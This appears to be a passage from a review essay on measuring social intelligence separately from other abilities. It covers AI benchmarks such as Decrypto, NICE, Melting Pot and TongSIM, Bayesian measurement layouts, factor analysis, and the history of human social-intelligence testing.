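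Two simple programs did well without any such reasoning. Each stores words as lists of numbers and looks for words with similar meanings. Pairs of these programs outperformed all the language models in Lupu and colleagues' main comparison because both partners followed an agreed procedure. As in Overcooked, a high score with a familiar partner therefore doesn't prove theory of mind.

To test the programs and models with human partners, Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games by human teams and then had each program or model take Bob's place, using the hints that the human Alice had given. The human teams won 40% of these games. Claude 3.7, the best model, won 17%, the other models won at most 7%, and the word programs won none. This test is fairer because every model gets the same hints, but it also depends on knowing what people associate with a word. For example, "clone" is a hint for "star"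 because programmers clone and star projects on the website GitHub.

The researchers also used the game for separate tests of theory of mind. In one, they asked Alice to predict Eve's guess. Most models predicted that Eve would guess correctly on nearly every turn, even the first, when she knows nothing about the keywords. She guessed correctly about 52% of the time. Newer reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 and o1 made this mistake, but the older Llama 3.1-70B did not.

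This last result is some evidence that the separate tests measure something other than general ability, because the more capable models did worse. In the game itself, by contrast, larger models generally played better, and when Lupu and colleagues varied the instructions in 625 ways for two Llama models, size remained the best predictor of performance. A version of the smaller Llama model with extra training on theory-of-mind data did slightly worse in the games with people. Lupu and colleagues didn't correlate Decrypto scores with general tests such as MMLU-Pro, so they haven't shown that the game measures a distinct social ability. They also warn that it doesn't test understanding of other agents' intentions or emotions.

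### NICE: one social ability per question

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, tests models without interaction. It begins by defining social intelligence, using psychological theories, interviews with ten experts and ratings from sixteen. The definition has four categories (cognition, interaction, experience and norms), divided into 11 dimensions and 34 narrower facets.

Qi and colleagues then wrote 137 questions, each intended to test one facet. Each question describes a situation and three possible responses, which the model must rank from best to worst. Only a completely correct ranking counts, so random guessing succeeds one time in six. They avoided copying real situations because these usually involve several abilities at once, which makes mistakes hard to interpret. Twelve evaluators who had not written the questions rated how well each one matched its intended ability,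 and the team revised questions that scored below 3.5 out of 5.

Five leading models from early 2026 answered 75% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 70% for 14 people. The models did worst on communication, scoring 43% compared with 52% for people. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest total but the highest communication score, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the two highest totals and the two lowest communication scores. Qi and colleagues conclude that communication is a relatively independent skill.

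That conclusion is premature. Communication has only 12 questions, so the gap between the best model (50%) and the worst (36%) is less than two questions. The comparison with people is also less certain than it appears, because Qi and colleagues ran each of the five models three times and counted the 15 runs as separate participants, even though a model usually gave the same answer each time.

Some questions may test more than their intended facet. One question about a first meeting included the response of bowing "at 180 degrees". Most people ranked it worst, but Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 always ranked it second. GPT-5.5's explanation described the bow as polite. The models may have misjudged the etiquette, or failed to picture how absurd such a bow would be.

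The evaluators' ratings are evidence that the questions appear to test the intended abilities, but not that general reasoning has little effect on the answers. Qi and colleagues don't report any correlations with tests of general ability, though with only five models these would be weak evidence anyway. NICE also leaves out much of what SocialGym and Decrypto test, because a model that ranks written responses never has to deal with someone who reacts to its choice.

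## Inferring separate abilities from mixed results

NICE isolates single social abilities by removing interaction. Testers can instead keep tasks that mix several abilities, rate how much of each ability every task demands, and infer an agent's abilities from its pattern of success and failure. This produces an ability profile, which estimates each ability separately instead of giving a single total score.

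### Four kinds of pass

Suppose a robot attempts each of four kinds of pass many times. Each pass is short or long, and the teammate either runs a fixed route or chooses its route in response to a defender.

| Pass | Teammate's route | Motor demand | Social demand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Fixed | Low | Low | 90% |
| Long | Fixed | High | Low | 36% |
| Short | Depends on the defender | Low | High | 72% |
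| Long | Depends on the defender | High | High | 29% |

If the two abilities multiply, high motor demand multiplies the success rate by a factor M, and high social demand by a factor S. The first two rows give M = 36 ÷ 90 = 0.4, and the first and third give S = 72 ÷ 90 = 0.8. M is lower, so this robot's main weakness is kicking rather than anticipating its teammate.

The last row tests the assumption that the abilities multiply. If they do, the success rate should be 90% × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 29%. If each demand instead subtracted a fixed amount, the robot would lose 54 points for the distance and 18 for the teammate, leaving 18%. The observed 29% supports multiplication if the robot made enough passes. With only 20 passes of each kind, the standard error would be about 10 points, too large to tell the two rules apart.

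If the tester used only the first and last kinds of pass, both demands would always rise together. The results would show that M × S = 0.32, but M = 0.4 with S = 0.8 would fit them as well as M = 0.8 with S = 0.4. Statisticians call such abilities "not identifiable" because different values predict exactly the same results. More passes of these two kinds would make the estimate of the product more precise but would not separate M from S.

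Software can still estimate each ability in this situation. If it starts by treating all values of M and S between 0 and 1 as equally likely, it will estimate both at about 0.60, each with a 95% interval from 0.33 to 0.97. The wide interval is the only warning that the test can't distinguish a clumsy robot from one that misreads its teammates.

In ordinary competitions, the demands on different abilities often rise together, because stronger opponents tend to move faster and coordinate better. To estimate these abilities separately, a tester has to include some unusual matches, such as games against fast opponents that do not coordinate.

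### Measurement layouts

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, extended this reasoning to many tasks and graded demands. They call their models measurement layouts. One of their examples is the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs had to find a reward in a simulated 3D arena. The method has five steps:

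1. Describe the features that could make each task hard. Here these were the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was to the left or right of the agent or behind it.
2. List the abilities and other traits that could affect the result. Burden and colleagues chose navigation, vision, a preference for turning left or right, and unexplained noise.
3. Specify how demands and abilities determine success.
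4. Use the agent's results to estimate its abilities.
5. Predict its results on tasks left out of the fourth step.

For the third step, they used a non-compensatory model like those in item response theory, because an agent that can't see the reward gains nothing from navigating well. Leaving out the left–right preference and the noise, the model is roughly

P = σ(navigation − distance and position) × σ(vision − smallness of the reward)

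The fourth step uses Bayesian inference. The software starts with a wide range of possible abilities and calculates how probable the agent's actual successes and failures would be under each combination. It gives more weight to combinations that make the results more probable, then produces a range of plausible values for each ability, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Burden and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of 68 agents, using its results on 69 tasks. One agent, Juohmaru, succeeded 54% of the time. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.50 on a scale up to 5.3 (standard deviation 1.08), and its estimated vision was 0.92 on a scale up to 1.9 (standard deviation 0.44). The estimates were still considerably uncertain after 69 tasks, even with only two abilities to infer.

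To test prediction, they repeatedly held out a fifth of the tasks. For agents that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, the model predicted the held-out results better than the agent's overall success rate did. The other agents nearly always failed or usually succeeded, so their results had less variation to explain.

### A blind test with known abilities

Nobody knew the competitors' true abilities, so Burden and colleagues also ran a blind test. Half of the research team invented 30 agents and simulated their results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. The other half inferred the agents' abilities from these results and described about 75% of the agents correctly. They were especially good at recognising agents that had object permanence but failed because of another weakness. Testing social intelligence with robot soccer requires the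 same kind of distinction.

The model failed to detect agents that imitated object permanence with a simple rule, such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. A soccer player that follows the rule "attack on the right" could go undetected by a measurement layout in the same way, because the model estimates whether an agent meets a demand, not how the agent does it.

Another agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups and passed just 10% of the others. The model had no feature for the type of task, and it estimated that the agent lacked object permanence and had trouble with platforms. The cup tasks were the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so the model attributed the effect of task type to platforms. Two features had also varied together in the reduced passing test.

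Estimates of object permanence had a typical error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the model, the error was 0.13. The method therefore works much better when the model includes everything that affects an agent's behaviour, which is hard for researchers to guarantee for agents they didn't design.

### The Melting Pot contest

The application most relevant to social ability is a contest based on the Melting Pot games, which have more than 50 small two-dimensional worlds and 250 test scenarios. In each scenario, the evaluated agents share a world with bots they have never encountered. The bots are a minority in some scenarios and a majority in others.

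*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) aims to isolate the ability to deal with new social situations, so it assumes that agents already know the physical world. This resembles Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo's exception for abilities that testers can take for granted. But two agents that have practised in the same world can still differ in how well they navigate it.

An agent can also score well because of the bots. In one cooking scenario in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), agents that acted at random earned 248 points and the best of the ordinary trained agents earned 253, presumably because the bots did nearly all of the cooking.

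*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 competition, whose final had 23 teams. The competition used four worlds and 51 new scenarios. In one world, Clean Up, some players have to spend time cleaning so that everyone can collect rewards. Each entry's score was the average reward of its own agents, excluding the bots' rewards.

The winning team had written a separate set of rules by hand for each world, including ways to tell its own agents from the bots. Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the bots with low rewards. In one video, two agents from the same entry killed the only bot and then shared its territory. Their coordination was good, but this was hardly the cooperation with strangers that the contest was meant to encourage. (A successor contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in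 Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, tested language-model agents instead.)

### Were the best entries the most prosocial?

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, fitted a measurement layout to each of 26 entries. The organisers had labelled every scenario to show which of 16 demands it contained. Tešić and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only the demands associated with lower scores, which left seven: dealing with newcomers, being a visitor, time pressure, following conventions, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

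In the model, an entry's expected score in a scenario is the product of seven factors, one for each demand. Each factor is the entry's matching ability if the scenario makes that demand, and otherwise the entry's "base chance", which is the same for all seven demands.

Higher-scoring entries tended to have a higher base chance, but they weren't consistently more prosocial. Some lower-scoring entries had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Tešić and colleagues conclude that leading entries may have gained much of their advantage where cooperation wasn't needed.

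The estimates support this only in part, because an ability in this model is hard to interpret without the base chance. The table compares the winning team's best entry with a lower-scoring entry from Team 4. The expected scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, come from applying the model's formula to the published estimates.

| Only demand in the scenario | Estimated ability: winner | Estimated ability: Team 4 | Expected score: winner | Expected score: Team 4 |
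|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Being a visitor | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Following conventions | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Reciprocity | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The base chances are 0.84 for the winner and 0.81 for Team 4. Without any demands, the expected score is the base chance raised to the seventh power, which widens the small difference between the teams. The expected scores, calculated from the unrounded base chances, are 0.29 and 0.22.

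Team 4's entry appears better than the winner at following conventions, but their expected scores are about the same when a scenario demands only that. Team 4's lower base chance counts six times in such a scenario, so its entry needs a higher ability to reach the same score. Its advantage in reciprocity does show up in the expected scores. The winner's largest advantage was as a visitor, one of the seven supposedly prosocial demands. But a good visitor isn't necessarily helpful, because a visitor can also profit from the bots' cooperation.

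A high base chance may also partly reflect social ability. The model leaves out demands such as flexibility and defence against others, and a scenario with none of the seven modelled demands may still involve these.

### How far to trust these profiles

The names of two abilities are partly arbitrary. Time pressure, choosing partners and ostracism were present in the same scenarios. Teaching and sanctioning also always occurred together. Tešić and colleagues kept the names "time pressure" and "teaching", but the results would have been identical under the other names. No analysis of these scenarios could show whether an entry was good at teaching others or at punishing them.

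The model also leaves out navigation, other physical skills, and the differences between the four worlds. An earlier analysis of eight entries included these differences, and the winner did worst of all in a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues expected this world, among others, to elicit reciprocity, so the winner's low estimate for reciprocity might reflect poor rules for that world.

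For several entries, neither the measurement layouts nor the other prediction methods worked well. Tešić and colleagues interpreted profiles only where the model explained more than 25% of the variance in held-out scores, a low threshold. Two less interpretable prediction programs were slightly more accurate.

Even this accuracy doesn't show that the model can predict results in new scenarios. For most entries, the data consisted of 16 average scores from each of the 51 scenarios. The training set contained 653 of these scores, which isn't a multiple of 16, so at least some of the test scores came from scenarios that were also in the training set.

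Some estimates were very uncertain. The 94% interval for one Team 9 entry's ability to deal with newcomers ran from 0.30 to 0.91. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the model treats repeated games in one scenario as independent evidence about an ability. Sixteen scores from one scenario are weak evidence of how an agent would meet the same demand in other scenarios.

### General demand scales

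Melting Pot's yes-or-no labels can't distinguish a slight demand from a severe one. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 graded scales for questions given to language models. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

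Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. One covers "mind modelling and social cognition", which includes reasoning about other agents' beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question may be at level 4 on the social cognition scale. It may be at level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

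The researchers wrote a description and three examples for every level, and the language model GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, with three people per question, and agreed on final ratings. Across the scales, GPT-4o's agreement with these final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

Ratings can agree and still be wrong, and the Sally–Anne example raises doubts about the social scale. As a rule of thumb, Zhou and colleagues intended a level 4 question to be one that about one person in 1,000 could answer. But most adults, and many young children, can say where Sally will look. If GPT-4o rated other social questions in the same way, a 4 for mind modelling would mean a much easier question than a 4 for physics, and abilities on the two scales would not be comparable.

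### What benchmarks demand

Researchers can use the ratings to look directly for contamination and under-coverage. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions' demand for that ability has an average of at least 2 and a standard deviation of at least 1. They call it specific if the average demand for every ability it doesn't claim to measure is below 2. No benchmark did well on both criteria.

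| Benchmark | What it claims to measure | What it was sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Knowledge of applied and social sciences |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Attention and scanning |
| TimeQA | Reasoning about time | Everyday knowledge |

The thresholds are a matter of judgement. A benchmark whose questions all required level 3 logic would count as insensitive to logic, although a model with no logical ability would fail it. The ratings can still explain results that seem puzzling when benchmarks are given a single label such as "reasoning". One DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K and 59.1% on GPQA, partly because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge.

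Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to estimate the abilities of 15 language models. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand and fitted a curve. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on mind modelling than other models.

This may not be a difference in social ability. To reduce the influence of other demands, the researchers excluded questions on which any other demand was higher than the one they were measuring. But a question at level 4 for both mind modelling and logic stayed in, so a model with weak logic could get a low social estimate. The evidence is also thin, because most benchmarks made no demand on mind modelling. Only about 300 questions did, and Zhou and colleagues (2025) advised caution for that reason in the preprint.

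### Factor analysis

Researchers must name the abilities in advance to use measurement layouts or demand scales. Factor analysis instead uses the scores of many agents on many tests to look for a few hidden variables, called factors, whose weighted sums reproduce the correlations between the tests. If agents that do well on one negotiation test also do well on others, but not on driving tests, the negotiation tests may share a factor.

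Researchers have to interpret and name each factor themselves, by looking at which tests depend on it most. Often, more than one set of factors fits the correlations between test scores. If uncorrelated factors for motor skill m and social skill s reproduce the correlations, then (m + s)/√2 and (m − s)/√2 reproduce them equally well. The second pair would describe agents by their overall skill and by whether they are more athletic or more social.

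The results also depend on which agents are tested. Zhou and colleagues describe two factor analyses of language models. One found three factors, which its researchers interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while the other found a single general factor. If good developers improve social and non-social abilities together, factor analysis may combine them into one factor, even though an agent could have one ability without the other. In SocialGym, for example, hidden-role ratings rose with scores on knowledge tests. Ten models would be far too few to determine the number of factors, however.

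Measurement layouts avoid this dependence by analysing each agent separately, but they need many varied tasks per agent. They also can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to include, whereas factor analysis might, through an unexpected pattern in the scores.

### Why good prediction doesn't prove the names right

Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a language model would answer a question correctly. They measured how often it gave a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 50%. The program scored 84% on new questions from familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A program that read the questions themselves needed much more computing power and did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

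This is good evidence that the ratings contain information about difficulty that carries over to other tests. It is weaker evidence that each scale measures what its name suggests, because swapping the labels "mind modelling" and "logical reasoning" throughout the data would not change the program's predictions.

A model that predicts well can also assume the wrong links between ability and success. In the passing example, only the last row could reveal this error, and many real tests have too few tasks of that kind.

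Testing the model on agents whose differences are already known is a stronger check, as in Burden and colleagues' blind test and MacAlpine and Stone's games with planted bad teammates. A tester could remove only an agent's ability to respond to its teammates, leave its movement unchanged, and fit the model again. If the navigation estimate fell as much as the social one, the model would not be separating the two abilities.

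## Whether social ability can be separated at all

Every method described so far assumes that social ability is distinct enough from other abilities to estimate separately. Psychologists have tried to show this in people since 1920, and for decades they mostly failed.

### Early tests and verbal ability

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike divided intelligence into three kinds, for dealing with ideas, objects and people. He defined the last kind, social intelligence, as the ability to understand and manage people of either sex and any age, and to act wisely towards them. Weis and Süß (2005) point out in *Social Intelligence* that this definition covers both understanding people and behaving well towards them. Most later definitions kept only one of the two.

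The best-known early test was the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In a shortened version, people chose solutions to social problems, remembered names and faces, answered true-or-false questions about human behaviour, matched statements to states of mind and picked the best endings for jokes. Scores correlated at up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence, which means the two shared up to about half of their variance. The test therefore lacked discriminant evidence, and because its scores did not agree with other measures of social intelligence, it lacked convergent evidence too.

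According to the Association for Psychological Science's *History, Her Story*, most leading psychometricians had dismissed this line of research by 1960, including Thorndike's son Robert. J. P. Guilford had not, and he and his colleagues replaced most of the text in the tests with pictures, asking people to complete a cartoon story or find the face that matched three others. They reported that scores on these tests had no substantial correlation with general intellectual ability. But when Riggio and colleagues gave people four of the tests in 1991, the scores grouped with those of a vocabulary test.

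Keating's 1978 study also failed to separate social from academic intelligence. He gave people three written social tests and three academic tests. The social tests correlated no more strongly with one another than with the academic tests, and no distinct social factor emerged. The social tests were also no better than the academic ones at predicting how well people got on socially, as judged by their peers.

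### What changed in the measures

In 1983 Ford and Tisak found a separate social factor. They had observers rate people's behavior in an interview, including whether they spoke effectively and responded to the questions. They also collected ratings from the participants and from people who knew them. These social measures correlated more strongly with one another than with academic tests. A year later, Frederiksen, Carlson and Ward asked people to play a doctor interviewing a patient. Performance in this role had few substantial correlations with academic intelligence, and some of those were negative.

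The main change was that people now had to behave socially instead of reading about social situations. Weis and Süß think written social tests overlap with academic ones because both are highly structured and present people with unfamiliar material. Observing behaviour removes much of this overlap.

Using observers' ratings to measure social ability also makes a separate factor easier to find because ratings differ from written tests in method as well as content. The two might correlate weakly even if they measured the same ability. Brown and Anthony showed how strong this effect can be in 1990, when they analysed academic tests together with ratings of social behaviour and personality. The measures grouped by method rather than by ability, with one factor for the academic tests, one for all the peer ratings and one for all the self-ratings.

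Later researchers therefore measured each ability in several ways, as Campbell and Fiske recommend, with mixed results. In a 1995 study by Wong and colleagues, the ability to perceive what others feel correlated at 0.67 with academic intelligence but only at 0.54 with skill in an actual first conversation. In 1997 Jones and Day found that the ability to think of many interpretations of an ambiguous social scene was distinct from academic problem solving, but that social knowledge was not. Two other studies, however, did separate social knowledge from academic intelligence.

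Weis and Süß used written, pictorial and video tests, and controlled statistically for the effect of written material. They found that social understanding, social memory and social knowledge formed three factors, which correlated at 0.42 to 0.50 and were separable from academic intelligence. Such results suggest that social intelligence consists of several related abilities, which may be one reason earlier researchers struggled to find a single factor.

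The broadest evidence comes from *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* (Bryan and Mayer, 2021), which combined 2,322 results from 87 studies. Abilities for reasoning about people were distinguishable from abilities for reasoning about things, such as shapes and quantities. Bryan and Mayer included only tests with right and wrong answers, so the difference can't be the result of comparing self-ratings with tests. However, they also counted emotional intelligence and the understanding of personality as people-centred abilities, and they had expected social intelligence to be harder to distinguish from thing-centred abilities than either of these.

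Distinct abilities can still be related. Bryan and Mayer note that different mental abilities typically correlate at about 0.3 to 0.5, so people who are good at one tend to be good at others.

### People who improve their teams

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) looked for social ability in what people contribute to a team. They first tested people alone on three tasks: memorising words, pictures and stories; finding the maximum of an unknown function; and completing patterns of shapes. They then randomly assigned the participants to teams of three, which did versions of the same tasks together. Each person worked in up to four teams, and the final sample had 255 people and 343 teams.

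For each team g, they calculated how far its results exceeded what its members' individual skills predicted:

T(g) = average over the tasks k of [G(g, k) − aₖ × Σ X(i, k)]

G(g, k) is the team's score on task k, X(i, k) is member i's score when working alone on that task, and the sum runs over the three members. The weight aₖ comes from fitting the prediction to all the teams. A person's "team player" index is the average of T over all their teams. One good result could come from the other members or luck, but someone whose randomly chosen teams keep scoring above their predictions is probably contributing something.

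Weidmann and Deming estimated that a person one standard deviation above average as a team player raises a team's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65% of the effect of individual skill at the task. When they simulated random allocations of people to teams, only 2.6% produced a team-player effect this large.

They also compared the index with IQ and with a test of emotion perception, in which people see a photograph of a pair of eyes and choose which of four words describes the person's state of mind.

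| Test | Correlation with total effect on teams | Correlation after accounting for task skill |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Emotion perception | 0.30 | 0.16 |

After accounting for task skill, only emotion perception had a statistically significant correlation with the index. Gender, age, education and the three measured personality traits did not.

The contrast with IQ is weaker than it looks. The IQ score came from the shapes task, and Weidmann and Deming had already accounted for skill at that task, which pushes the correlation toward zero. With 255 people, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gap between 0.16 for emotion perception and 0.05 for IQ could be due to chance. The link with emotion perception is still informative, especially as it persisted when they controlled for other characteristics. It may also be stronger than 0.16, because an index based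 on at most four teams is noisy.

A further check used a code-breaking task that was not used to calculate the index. Teams with better team players did somewhat better on it, but the difference was not statistically significant. An average of the index and the emotion test predicted these results about as well as IQ did.

The experiment gives some hints about what good team players do. In the memory task, most teams had each member memorise a different part of the material, yet people still remembered more when their teammates were good at perceiving emotions. Teams with a good team player were also less likely to finish the shapes task early. Weidmann and Deming found no evidence that good team players improved how teams divided the work, and suggest that they make others try harder. If they are right, the index may partly reflect an ability to motivate people, which has no obvious counterpart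 among soccer robots.

The correction that researchers applied to drop-in soccer counted cooperation between copies of a player as individual skill. Weidmann and Deming's design avoids this problem by measuring individual skill while people work alone. But it needs tasks that one person can also do alone, which rules out a soccer match. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) have since extended repeated random assignment to managers, to find those who consistently cause their teams to produce more.

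### Apes and children

Comparisons between species are another kind of evidence. Tests for animals usually suit only one species, but Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo cite comparisons of apes and human children as an exception. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. One set covered the physical world, including space, quantities and causes. The other covered the social world, including learning from a demonstration, following someone's gaze and understanding intentions.

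The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tests, but the children did much better on the social ones. If the children had simply been more intelligent in general, they should have done better on both.

The experimenters were human, so the children interacted with their own species and the apes did not, which may explain some of the gap. A difference between species also doesn't show that physical and social ability vary separately among individuals. In a later analysis, Herrmann and colleagues found that physical and social tests formed separate factors among the children, but a single factor among the chimpanzees, apart from a separate one for space. Whether social ability is separable may therefore depend on who takes the test, and a finding about people need not hold for robots or language models.

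### General intelligence as a special case

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo ask whether social intelligence can be fully separated from general intelligence. They also raise the possibility that general intelligence is a special case of social intelligence in which the other agents hardly matter. Their definition allows this because a tester can choose other agents that do nothing.

One can equally argue the opposite, that a sufficiently broad test of general intelligence already includes every social situation because other agents are part of an agent's environment. Both arguments follow from definitions, and neither shows whether social and general ability are separate in real agents. To find out, researchers need agents that perform equally well alone but differently with others, which is roughly what Weidmann and Deming looked for.

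A broad test may also include social situations but give them almost no weight. Some formal measures of intelligence average an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. In the standard version, each additional bit in an environment's shortest description halves its weight. A capable opponent takes many bits to describe, and if including one adds 1,000 bits, the environment counts 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less than it would without the opponent. An agent could then get an excellent score even if it were very bad at dealing with other agents. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe warned that such measures might not capture social intelligence.

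Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe a circular problem with restricting the test to environments that contain other agents. To create rich social situations, a tester has to choose socially intelligent agents as company, but the test is meant to find out which agents are socially intelligent. One proposal is to start with some set of agents, give more weight to those that perform best, and use the new mixture as company in the next round. This makes the company stronger, but not necessarily more socially intelligent. In robot soccer, the first few rounds would probably select the robots that walk best.

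Samuel Alexander has argued that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's problem also affects many other specialised areas of AI. His solution is to let a test simulate the agent that is taking it. For example, a test could pair an agent with a copy of itself. The test's description stays short because the agent being tested supplies the difficult part. The agent doesn't need to be redesigned, since it can respond to its observations as usual.

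Testing an agent with copies of itself would help with under-coverage, because even a simple test could include a partner as capable as the agent. It would do less about contamination. In a symmetrical contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, every agent averages zero against its own copy, so good and bad agents get the same score. In a cooperative game, two copies share the same habits and may do well without understanding each other, as happened in Overcooked. Faster robots would also still score more goals together than slower ones.

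### The case for mixed tests

The history of human testing provides a good argument against stripping tests down, because doing so may replace one unwanted influence on scores with another. The George Washington test removed physical skill, time pressure and real people, but it depended heavily on verbal ability. A test has to present a social situation in some form, and every form requires other abilities. Reading takes verbal skill, watching a video takes attention, and Decrypto takes knowledge of word associations.

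Separating social ability from other abilities may also remove part of what the test is meant to measure. Thorndike's definition of social intelligence includes acting wisely, which a questionnaire can't test. *Quantifying social performance* notes that researchers have mostly relied on self-reports and on performance tests that aren't social. Even a game that perfectly measured how well players understand intentions would miss their ability to act on that understanding in time.

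In life, people use social skills while doing something else. A nurse reassures a patient while changing a bandage, and a midfielder watches teammates while controlling the ball. Someone who can judge other people's intentions only when sitting still lacks something important. On this view, walking and kicking belong in the test, because it is meant to measure how well someone combines them with social judgement.

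RoboCup's long-term goal of beating the human World Cup winners requires this combination. Mozgovoy and colleagues defend team sports as a test of AI for similar reasons. They describe team behaviour as a complex mix of individual and group tactics, in which professionals predict what teammates and opponents will do and adapt quickly when a prediction is wrong. Players also have to regroup after a failed attack and adjust when a teammate is injured.

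Mozgovoy and colleagues add that sports organisations have spent a long time improving this test by changing the rules when a dull but effective tactic spreads. Soccer's offside rule stops attackers from waiting near the goal, and revisions in 1925 and 1990 limited defenders' ability to exploit it. A 1992 rule stopped goalkeepers from handling passes from teammates, which had been a way to waste time. Few artificial benchmarks have been worked on so much to prevent players from winning without interesting team play.

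Even supporters of mixed tests separate abilities when they want to make progress. Mozgovoy and colleagues note that RoboCup has different leagues for relatively isolated problems, such as hardware, vision and team strategy. They also recommend starting with two-player beach volleyball, then five-a-side soccer, before the full game.

### Seating guests in a simulated room

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) also argue for integration in *TongSIM*, a platform for testing AI agents in simulated homes and a simulated town. They say that benchmarks for isolated tasks can't measure how well a model combines perception, reasoning and action. One of the platform's tests, in which an agent has to seat a group of guests, has its own paper, *S3IT* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

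A language model plays each guest. The agent asks the guests what they want, explores the room through images and then assigns the seats. Guests may want to see the television, use chopsticks or sit beside a classmate, and some have quarrelled and should not sit next to each other. A program checks which wishes the seating plan satisfies and scores the plan out of 100.

On ten problems, three people averaged 84.7, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.4. The difference came mainly from the physical wishes, where the people scored 90.6 and the model 36.3. The people and the model did almost equally well at keeping quarrelling guests apart. Sun and colleagues then gave three models accurate information about the room, so they didn't have to work it out from images. The table shows the results on the full test of 70 problems.

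| Model | Total score | Total with accurate room information | Social wishes | Social wishes with accurate room information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8 | 74.8 | 56.2 | 66.7 |
| o3 | 43.1 | 79.8 | 53.8 | 75.0 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 28.3 | 75.5 | 43.0 | 61.2 |

The gap between the best and the worst model shrank from 19.5 points to 5, so most of the difference had come from perception. Gemini dropped from first place to last, though it was only slightly behind Doubao. Even the score for social wishes depended on perception, since an agent can't seat two classmates together if it doesn't know which chairs are next to each other. A separate "social" score can therefore still depend on other abilities.

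The seating test also covers only part of social intelligence. The guests state their wishes when asked, so the agent doesn't have to detect lies or infer hidden intentions. Sun and colleagues say they are testing reasoning about explicit social information, not theory of mind.

### Predicting a result and explaining it

Mixed tests are easiest to defend when the aim is to predict performance in similar settings. Someone who wants an agent to seat guests using only a camera should choose by the total score in the first column. Removing the effect of perception would be a mistake, because the agent will need perception for the job.

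The score is much less useful for explaining the result. A developer who concluded from Doubao's score of 28.3 that it couldn't reason about guests would try to improve the wrong ability. The explanation also matters for predicting results in a new setting. If the agent receives a floor plan, the ranking in the first column no longer holds, although the guests and their wishes are the same. Similarly, a soccer team that wins because its robots walk well may have no advantage in a task where robots stand still and negotiate.

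Researchers who want to measure integration itself still need to measure the separate abilities. Suppose a robot kicks accurately 80% of the time when it has no decision to make, and chooses the right pass 90% of the time when it doesn't have to kick. If combining the two made neither worse, and errors in one were unrelated to errors in the other, 72% of its passes would succeed. If only 50% succeed, the 22-point shortfall is evidence that the robot has trouble combining them. Another robot could also succeed 50% of the time, with the same match results, because it kicks accurately only 56% of the time rather than because it has trouble combining the two abilities.
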